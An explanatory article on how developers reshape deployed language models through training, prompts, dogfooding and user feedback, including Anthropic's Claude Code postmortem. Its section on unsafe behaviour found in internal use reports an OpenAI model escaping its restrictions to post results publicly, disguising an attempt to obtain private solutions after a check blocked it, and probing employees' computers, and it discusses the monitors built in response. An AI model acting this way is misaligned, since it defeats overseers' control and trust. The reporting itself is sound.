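# Dogfooding and customer feedback in shaping how deployed language models behave

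## How a deployed model's behaviour is changed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build these models into products for writing, programming and advice, and keep changing them after release. Much of what the companies learn about a model's faults comes from what customers click on, what they complain about and whether they stop using the product. The rest of the evidence from everyday use comes from the companies' own employees, who use the product for real work, partly to find its faults. The software industry calls this practice dogfooding.

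The term "dogfooding" comes from Microsoft in the late 1980s. GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* recounts the story that Paul Maritz, a former Microsoft executive, told on a podcast. Jim Harris, an early head of sales, liked to ask after a presentation whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Maritz, who was then in charge of LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers, wrote to his team that they would have to become the users. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the name caught on. According to The New Republic, the first recorded use was in 1988, and Maritz's email said that they would have to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves". By the time of *Microspeak* (2011), a Microsoft column on company jargon, the practice was routine. The Exchange team, which made the mail server, moved its entire staff onto a server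 running a recent build.

### Why a language model differs from ordinary software

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion of them. If a mail server loses a message, an engineer can look for the lines of code responsible, change them, and run the same case again to confirm the repair. Replies that are too long or too flattering can't be fixed this way, because no engineer wrote a rule that produces them.

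Running the same case again is also less informative. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model would always take the most probable next piece of text, but it still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 pieces of text, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a very slightly different total, which occasionally changes the model's choice between two almost equally probable words.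 When Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched. Commercial chatbots generally run with some randomness switched on, so their users should see more variation than this.

One bad reply may therefore be bad luck, and one good reply after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running each test several times for this reason. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises developers to track overall pass rates over time.

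Training a model to behave a certain way in one setting can also change its behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI trained its models to adopt a playful style. The scoring for that style favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, such replies scored higher than other replies to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the scoring only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet as creature words became more common with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, perhaps with help from later training on text that earlier models had written. It does not report training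 a comparison model without the Nerdy scoring, which would have been the decisive test, but the parallel rise is hard to explain otherwise.

### Post-training

Most deliberate changes to a model's character happen in post-training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This produces a base model that is good at continuing text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this order the standard one and notes that many leading open-source models follow it.

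Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. The developer collects prompts paired with such responses, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. The developer's system gives each one a score, called a reward signal, then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from expert examples. A customer's thumbs-down doesn't give the model a good answer to imitate, but a developer can turn it into a score for reinforcement learning.

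Some scores come from a program, such as one that checks whether computer code passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's judgements. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the best-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. People ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward. The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. There were about 40 raters, mostly English speakers, and the result reflects their taste. Scores on some unrelated language tests also fell, another unintended change in behaviour.

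Post-training took far less computation than pre-training. For the largest models in that project, fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. These figures leave out the raters' pay and are too old to indicate present budgets, but they help to explain how developers came to post-train the same base model repeatedly.

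### How the weighting of rewards picks a winner

A developer rarely wants just one thing from a response. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among its considerations, and says that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the behaviour that results. The usual method is a weighted sum. With two signals, r₁ and r₂, the total reward is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

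where w₁ and w₂ are multipliers that the developer chooses (unrelated to the weights inside the network).

In a hypothetical case, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money. One response points out the loss, while the other praises the plan and mentions the loss in passing. The first signal scores each response's accuracy, and the second predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up.

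| Response | Accuracy | Predicted approval | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With most of the weight on accuracy, the candid response gets the higher combined score, and training makes candour more likely. With equal weights, the flattering response scores higher, even though the responses and their individual scores haven't changed. If the two weights add up to 1, the result flips when the weight on accuracy drops below about 0.56. A developer can cause this flip without changing the accuracy signal, just by adding a new signal. OpenAI believes something similar contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

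Training can also discard the size of the lead. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group holds only two responses, the winner always gets about +0.71 and the loser about −0.71. The candid response's lead of 0.22 and the flattering response's lead of 0.05 would push the model equally hard, in opposite directions. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of information as a defect of GRPO when it handles several rewards, and proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them up. Real groups are larger and lose less information, though according to the paper's analysis the problem remains.

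The weights also don't reliably give each objective the priority they appear to. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, the model often improves on the easy one whatever the weights. According to *CorrGRPO* (2026), correlated rewards with a large numerical range can also dominate those with a small one. One remedy that Liu and colleagues tested is to give the easy reward only when the hard one has reached a threshold. If the business-plan example rewarded approval only when accuracy was at least 0.7, the flattering response would total 0.25 under equal weights, well below the candid one.

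### What a developer can change after a complaint

Besides retraining a deployed model, a developer can change its behaviour by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text. It can also change a default setting in the product or the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, one of each of these kinds, that went wrong within seven weeks of 2026. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights had not been the problem.

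Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Because they could raise the effort themselves, Anthropic at first kept the new default and made the setting easier to notice with startup messages and a selector. Most users still kept the default. After hearing from more customers, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

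On March 26, a bug appeared in the harness. Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it on every later turn too. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it seemed forgetful to users. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after searching for the cause for more than a week.

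On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final response. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and found that this line caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed it on April 20 and now runs a broad suite of tests for every change to that prompt.

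Training an improved model has taken OpenAI much longer than changing a system prompt or restoring an earlier model. Its response to the April 2025 update began with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night. It started restoring the previous model on the Monday, which took around 24 hours. By comparison, in roughly a year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, or one every two to three months. A training fix can also come too late for the next model. OpenAI removed the faulty reward behind the goblin mentions and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Retiring the Nerdy personality had reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4, but they increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool.

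Judging by these cases, the levers compare roughly as follows.

| Lever | Speed | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product default | Immediate, once the developer decides | Little engineering, but a change in speed or quality for everyone who keeps the default | Easy, and users can often override it |
| System prompt | Hours | Almost nothing to write; testing for side effects is the real expense | Easy: remove the line |
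| Harness | Days, or weeks if the cause is obscure | Ordinary engineering and code review | Easy once engineers find the fault |
| Model weights | Often months for a new general-purpose version; about a day to restore an old one | Training data, computation and a full round of tests | Possible if the developer kept the old version, with the loss of every other improvement in the new one |

Restoring an old checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, undoes a bad update, but it doesn't remove text that the bad version wrote and that has since entered another model's training data. A quicker fix, such as an instruction, can suppress a habit in one product, but the tendency stays in the weights. Developers often use several methods at once. For example, Anthropic used training, prompting and changes to the product's display to make Claude less wordy.

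### From complaint to release

Developers test whether a change works before releasing it to everyone. An offline evaluation is any test of a model that involves no live users. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave.

These tests are one step in a loop. The developer collects explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report, and implicit feedback, which it infers from behaviour such as a user rephrasing the same request. Its staff then interpret the feedback, which includes working out whether a problem comes from the weights, the prompt, the harness, a default or chance. They choose which problems to address first, make a change, and test it for both the intended improvement and regressions, meaning behaviour that is worse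 than in the previous version. If the results satisfy them, they release the new version, often to a small share of users at first, and complaints about it start the loop again. Old complaints can also be turned into tests, and Anthropic suggests that a team start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Anthropic at first made quick changes to Claude Code in response to feedback from employees and outside users. It added evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and then for Claude Code's tendency to build more than the user had asked for.

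## Staff using their own model

Anthropic's employees call dogfooding "ant fooding". Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, described the process to the programmer Simon Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Her team gives a new feature to everyone at Anthropic, and to some early customers who criticise it bluntly, then reworks it until people like it. The team releases it to the public only if enough employees use it and enough of them keep using it. Wu gave no figures for either requirement. An employee who stops using a feature therefore makes its release less likely, even without complaining.

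### Who gets an early version

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code before it was released to the public. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an early podcast interview, the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, recalls giving it to his core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The number of daily users rose very steeply for days, which persuaded him to offer the tool to outsiders. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, the entire company was using it within two months.

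The people who build Claude Code must now use it. Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, lists dogfooding among the team's fixed rules in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, and the rule also covers colleagues from other departments who work with the team. Dogfooding has also replaced some of the team's planning. The team once wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by the third month. It now builds a prototype, gets many employees to use it, and acts on what they report.

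OpenAI reported that by December 2025 more than 92% of its technical staff were using Codex, and that Codex reviewed every proposed change to the company's code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes even heavier use, in which Codex wrote all of a product's code, about a million lines. The product had daily users inside the company and a group of outside testers. The engineers who directed the work were dogfooding Codex, while colleagues who used the product were testing what Codex had built.

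### How reports come in and fixes go out

Claude Code's internal feedback channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, gets a new message every 5 to 10 minutes around the clock, according to O'Reilly's account of an interview with Wu at its own event. Yang (2025) likewise writes in *Inside Claude Code* that the team gets user feedback every 10 minutes. Many of the engineers watch the channel for complaints about features they built and fix the problems without waiting to be assigned the work. The team releases new versions to employees many times a day, so a fix could reach the person who asked for it within hours, although Wu didn't give a typical time.

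Claude now reads some of the feedback and helps fix bugs. Fung used to go through the customer feedback channels every morning, and now has Claude summarise them automatically. One of Wu's colleagues scheduled Claude Code to search the internal channel for reports that nobody had answered within 24 hours and to propose a code change for each. Wu had introduced a small bug in the way prompts interacted with automatic suggestions. When she went to fix it, she found that her colleague's Claude already had. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside Slack, can do similar work for a whole team by watching a channel of bug reports, writing a fix for each one, and notifying the engineer who last changed that part of the code.

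Similarly, OpenAI reports that its engineers often paste a user's request into Codex and have it write a rough draft of the code, which they refine later. StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo* describes weekly demonstrations that Vassallo runs so that his team knows what Codex can currently do. Its abilities change quickly enough that an engineer's impression from last month may be wrong. His colleagues also have a channel for posting what they have released and how Codex helped.

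Most of these quick repairs change the software around the model. Complaints about how the model itself behaves take longer to resolve. Wu's examples include Claude Code telling people it's time to go to sleep, and stopping after two of five parts of a task to ask whether to continue. Her team ranks such complaints and writes a test for each, starting with the most important, but she says coverage is still incomplete.

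Without a good test, developers have to rely on the opinion of staff. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, introduced the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question. How often a model should interrupt someone is partly a matter of taste, and the team had few evaluations at the time, so it relied heavily on "ant fooding", in which staff use the tool themselves.

### Anthropic's study of its employees

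Anthropic (2025) studied how its own engineers and researchers were using Claude in August 2025. A survey posted in several internal Slack channels drew 68 responses, and direct messages to 207 people across 20 teams drew another 64. The researchers then interviewed 53 of these 132 people. They also used a privacy-preserving tool to classify 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, to compare what people said with what they did.

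On average, respondents estimated they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. The most common daily uses were fixing errors in code (55% of respondents) and understanding existing code (42%). But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Most read and checked Claude's output as they worked, which put them in a good position to notice faults.

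The work in the transcripts changed quickly. Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input averaged 9.8 actions per transcript in February and 21.2 in August. Human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Transcripts that involved building a new feature rose from 14.3% of the total to 36.9%, and those that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much the total amount of work grew. But they suggest that tests copied from employees' work in February would have been a poor match for their work by August.

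In interviews, people said they preferred to give Claude tasks whose results were easy to check, tasks that were dull or separate from the rest of a project, and code whose quality didn't matter much. They kept most high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. This is sensible, but it means dogfooding can miss some faults, because engineers who expect the model to do a task badly do it themselves and nobody files a report. Several interviewees said they gave Claude harder tasks as they gradually came to trust it, so some of these faults may be found later.

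The self-reported gains deserve some scepticism. The survey wasn't anonymous, and employees were assessing their employer's product. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer, and everyone had to remember how they had worked a year before. Anthropic cites research by METR, a non-profit that studies AI, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI had sped them up on code they knew well. Anthropic's engineers did each merge 67% more code changes per day when they adopted Claude Code, which is consistent with the survey, but that figure measures only quantity. The study covered Claude's effect on people's work and didn't measure how many of the model's faults they noticed or reported.

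More recent figures are higher and no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The company also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds in employees' sessions without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model grades the sessions, and changes in what employees attempt can also affect the rate.

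### What employees can supply that customers rarely do

An employee who finds a fault can often share the whole session where it happened, and may know the product's code well enough to guess the cause. A company also faces fewer obstacles to reading its own engineers' work than a customer's private code.

Few customers could match the scale of some of that work. *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

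Sessions like these can be used to test models. Anthropic's researchers went through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a colleague had been investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. They picked out 129 moments at which the colleague had taken a wrong turn before getting back on track. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's, and for this it needed a full record of how the investigation had turned out. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The figures are more useful for comparing one model with another than for comparing models with researchers. They don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers,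 because Anthropic chose only moments at which the researcher had gone wrong.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor that runs models from several developers, has built a test suite called CursorBench from its engineers' sessions. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies both a realistic request and a solution that an engineer accepted. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's private code, so they are less likely to have been in models' training data. The requests are deliberately short and vague, like the ones engineers write. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task consists of an error trace and the word "fix". Cursor replaces tasks every few months to keep up with its engineers, and the amount of code involved in a typical problem has roughly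 doubled since the first version.

Customers sometimes provide equally good evidence. After the Claude Code failures of spring 2026, Anthropic credited users with identifying the problems, even though its own employees had been using the product throughout. These users had sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### How employees differ from customers

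One difference between staff and customers is cost. When Cherny and Wu spoke to Latent Space, Claude Code was free for Anthropic's staff, and some employees were using thousands of dollars' worth in a day by automating large jobs. The average active user cost about $6 a day. An employee who doesn't pay has little reason to care if a task takes twice as much computation as it should, but a customer may hit a usage limit because of it.

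Employees also tend to be better at catching the model's mistakes. One security engineer in Anthropic's staff study recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it would have looked good to anyone too inexperienced to see the problem. A novice might have accepted it and had nothing to report. Some Anthropic employees are less technical, and about half of their Claude Code sessions in August 2025 were for debugging. But they have colleagues who can help, and a customer working alone may not.

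The work differs too. Anthropic's pre-training team used Claude Code largely to build new features, many of them for running extra experiments. Its security team used nearly half its sessions to understand code. A customer maintaining an old payroll system may need quite different things from the same model.

Patience with a product's faults is harder to measure. Employees on the Claude Code team have to use the product, can expect a fix, and learn which tasks not to give it, whereas a dissatisfied customer can switch to another company's tool.

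Even among employees, one person's use of a product can be a poor guide to another's. Wu told Willison that she hadn't seen the point of remote control, a feature that lets people use a phone to control a Claude Code session running on their computer. She started her own tasks on her phone and ran them in the cloud. After the release, many people told her that they left their laptops plugged in at night and controlled them from the couch. Her team is now developing the feature further.

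These differences would bias the evidence from dogfooding even if the model behaved identically for everyone. A group's overall failure rate is a weighted average over the kinds of work it does:

F = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …

Here each s is the share of the group's work that is of one kind, and each f is the model's failure rate on that kind. Suppose a model fails in 10% of fresh sessions and 40% of sessions resumed after a break. If employees resume only 5% of their sessions, they see a failure rate of 11.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 10%. Customers who resume half of their sessions see a rate of 25%.

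If the developer knows how customers divide their time, it can correct for this by giving employees' resumed sessions more weight, but only if there are enough of those sessions to estimate the failure rate. The early customers who test features alongside Anthropic's staff are a partial remedy, as are the checks on live traffic that Jain describes at Cursor. Those checks catch cases in which the output passes an automatic grader but feels worse to the programmer using it.

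### Why employees missed the Claude Code faults

The three changes that damaged Claude Code in March and April 2026 got past employees and internal tests for different reasons. The dates and explanations below come from Anthropic's public postmortem.

| Change | In force | What users noticed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Less intelligent answers | Internal tests showed a slight loss of quality and a large saving in time, which Anthropic thought worthwhile |
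| Older reasoning cleared on every turn after a long break | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | It needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments got in the way of reproducing it |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Worse code | The evaluations that Anthropic ran before release showed no harm |

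Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected a different portion of users at a different time. Two of the changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and none was in effect between April 10 and April 16. Together, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced at first. Anthropic could immediately rule out one explanation because the service that runs the models for outside programmers was unaffected.

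Internal testing of the lower effort setting worked quite well, showing that answers would be slightly worse and much faster for most tasks. But Anthropic misjudged whether customers would care more about quality or speed. It had made the lower setting the default in response to complaints about long waits, but other users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic has since gone further in that direction, setting the default for Opus 4.7 one level above "high".

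The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning came from a change meant to save users money. When someone sends a message, the system can reuse a stored copy of the earlier conversation, called a cache, instead of processing it all again. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the system has to reprocess the whole conversation. Removing old reasoning at that point would make the first message after a break cheaper.

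The bug repeated this removal on every later turn, so if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing its cache, so later messages took more computation to process. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. Staff who could use Claude Code freely had less reason to notice that symptom.

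This bug passed several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated testing, and dogfooding, partly because employees weren't running quite the same product as customers. An experiment with message queuing, running only on Anthropic's internal servers, made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the display of Claude's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it there even when testing the customer version.

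Anthropic described the conditions for the bug as a corner case, but they were routine for Willison. In a note on Anthropic's postmortem, he wrote that he often left Claude Code sessions for an hour, or for a day or more, before returning. He had 11 such sessions open at the time, after closing dozens more, and guessed that he spent more time writing prompts in old sessions than in new ones. The bug would have affected most of his work, but he is an unusually heavy user, so his account doesn't establish how common the habit is.

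The brevity instruction caused a subtler problem, which Anthropic attributes to its combination with other changes to the prompt. No individual user, inside or outside the company, could reliably notice a drop of 3%. If a success rate fell from 70% to 67%, for example, a standard comparison would need about 3,800 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% false-alarm threshold. Several weeks of employees finding nothing wrong was therefore weak evidence that the instruction was harmless.

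Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, instead of the version it uses to test new features. This should expose faults that internal experiments would otherwise hide. It probably wouldn't have been enough to catch the reasoning bug, which tests of the public version also missed. To see the bug, someone would also have had to return to idle sessions in a setting where the display change didn't suppress it.

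Other remedies deal more directly with that problem. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent will now get a trial period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual release. Anthropic will run its prompt tests on each model separately and is improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the faulty change and all the related code, it found the bug running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change contained the fault, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

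The delay itself also harmed customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later described some changes as improvements it had announced in its public list of updates. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

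Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but denied deliberately making its models worse. It attributed the faults to the technical causes described in its postmortem.

The outside measurements in Nolan's article are hard to assess. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. The article doesn't describe the test further. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are so close that they provide almost no evidence of a decline.

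### Unsafe behaviour found through internal use

Employees also test a model's safety controls before the public does. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Code's auto mode in January 2026, and the public got it on March 24. In this mode, a second model checks each action before Claude takes it, so the user doesn't have to approve every one. By July, almost everyone at the company was using it, Wu told Willison. Anthropic also paid outside testers to try to trick it, which is useful because employees doing their normal work have no reason to attack their own tools.

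Internal use sometimes reveals that existing controls are inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access and monitored the model's activity. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

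In one case, the user had told the model to share its results only on Slack. The model was working on a public contest whose instructions told participants to post results to an outside website. It followed those instructions instead and posted them there, getting past the restrictions meant to contain it. The results were harmless: an improved way of training a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing.

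OpenAI's evaluations before this internal release hadn't captured such behaviour. They suited models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the company's safeguards checked one action at a time. A long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which its models had been getting worse at as sessions lengthened. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Finally, it made the model's actions easier for users to see.

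To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model searched its user's other computers and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

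Another advantage of automatic monitoring is that it doesn't depend on employees noticing a problem. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI says a monitor for its internal coding sessions flagged every case that employees had reported, and some others.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but he didn't accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer. If models will break restrictions to finish a task, he argued, developers can't count on catching them as they get better at it. His objection applies only partly, since OpenAI also changed the model's training. But a few weeks of close supervision without a serious incident can't show how a more capable model would behave.

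Giving an early model to employees is therefore a risk in itself. The harmless contest entry left the company before anyone could stop it, and the same could happen with something dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which followed in August 2026, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the precautions OpenAI announced include stronger isolation for code that models write, cutting models off from the internet, continuous security testing, and closer monitoring of models' reasoning during long sessions and training runs. These precautions also limit what dogfooding can find. A model without internet access is safer to try out, but employees can't use it for all of their ordinary work, and some faults appear only during that work.

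## What users' clicks, edits and replies tell a developer

Customers use a model for more kinds of work than its developer's staff do, but few explain what they thought of it. For *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, but they repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. These figures don't measure how many answers were bad, because many people who dislike an answer never click, and someone who repeats a request may just want another version of a poem.

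Developers can learn different things from users' clicks, edits and replies, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after weeks. Any of these signals can also have a cause unrelated to the quality of the answer.

| Signal | What the developer records | How soon | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | A rating of one answer, often with the whole conversation | Seconds | A slip of the finger, or annoyance with the product in general |
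| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user preferred | Seconds to minutes | The length, style or position of the answers |
| Bug report | A description, often with a transcript | Minutes to days | The harness, the system prompt or the user's own computer |
| Accepted or kept edit | The suggestion, the surrounding text and what the user did | Seconds, or longer to see whether the edit survives | Accepting text in order to rework it; ignoring a suggestion without reading it |
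| Rephrased request | Two similar messages in a row | The next message | A vague first request |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user's own words | The next message | A change of mind, or a detail the user forgot to mention |
| Abandonment | The time of the last message | After a waiting period that the developer chooses | The user got what they needed, or went to lunch |
| Return visit | Later sessions from the same account | Days or weeks | Habit, price, a deadline or an employer's choice of product |
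| Talk with a business customer or early-access partner | Notes, examples and sometimes shared logs | Days to months | The priorities of whoever attends the meeting |

### Ratings, comparisons and reports

A thumbs-down identifies a bad answer but not what was wrong with it. Hong and colleagues had a Claude model suggest the cause of 1,000 cases of negative feedback, then grouped the causes and had people check them. The most common was long-windedness or repetition (34.3%), followed by leaving the task incomplete (24.8%). Factual errors accounted for only 11.0%. This may be partly because users can easily tell that an answer is too long but may not notice a false statement.

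Even experienced readers have trouble telling whether a user was satisfied. Three people who had worked in customer service judged sets of 50 cases, half good and half bad, and were right 66% to 74% of the time. The best of 26 general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75.3% on a larger set. It recognised 89.1% of the good answers but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and the other models also tended to rate answers too favourably. A developer that uses a model to estimate satisfaction will therefore tend to overestimate it.

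Emoji reactions work much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Meta has used one, "Love", as a training signal. Sharing an answer is more ambiguous, because people share both answers they admire and answers they want to complain about.

When a user chooses between two answers side by side, the same person judges both, so it matters less whether that person is generous or harsh. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. The choice doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also point out that people go to the site to evaluate models. Their conversations are shorter than those of people doing everyday tasks and contain more odd or poorly defined requests.

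A bug report can give the developer enough detail to reproduce the fault. When people send transcripts through Claude Code's feedback command, Anthropic keeps them for five years. Claude Code also sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?", but records only the rating. A fall in those ratings could alert Anthropic to a problem like the ones in spring 2026, but the engineers would need transcripts to find the cause.

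### Accepted suggestions

A programming assistant gets a response to nearly everything it suggests, because the programmer has to do something next. GitHub Copilot shows a grey suggestion when the programmer pauses. Pressing a key accepts it, and continuing to type rejects it. For *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied two weeks of Copilot's logs from 535 people at Microsoft who were writing Python. For each event, the logs contained the time, the programmer's action, the suggestion and the prompt that produced it. The programmers accepted 33,523 of 168,807 suggestions, or about 20%. (The paper gives 21.4%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

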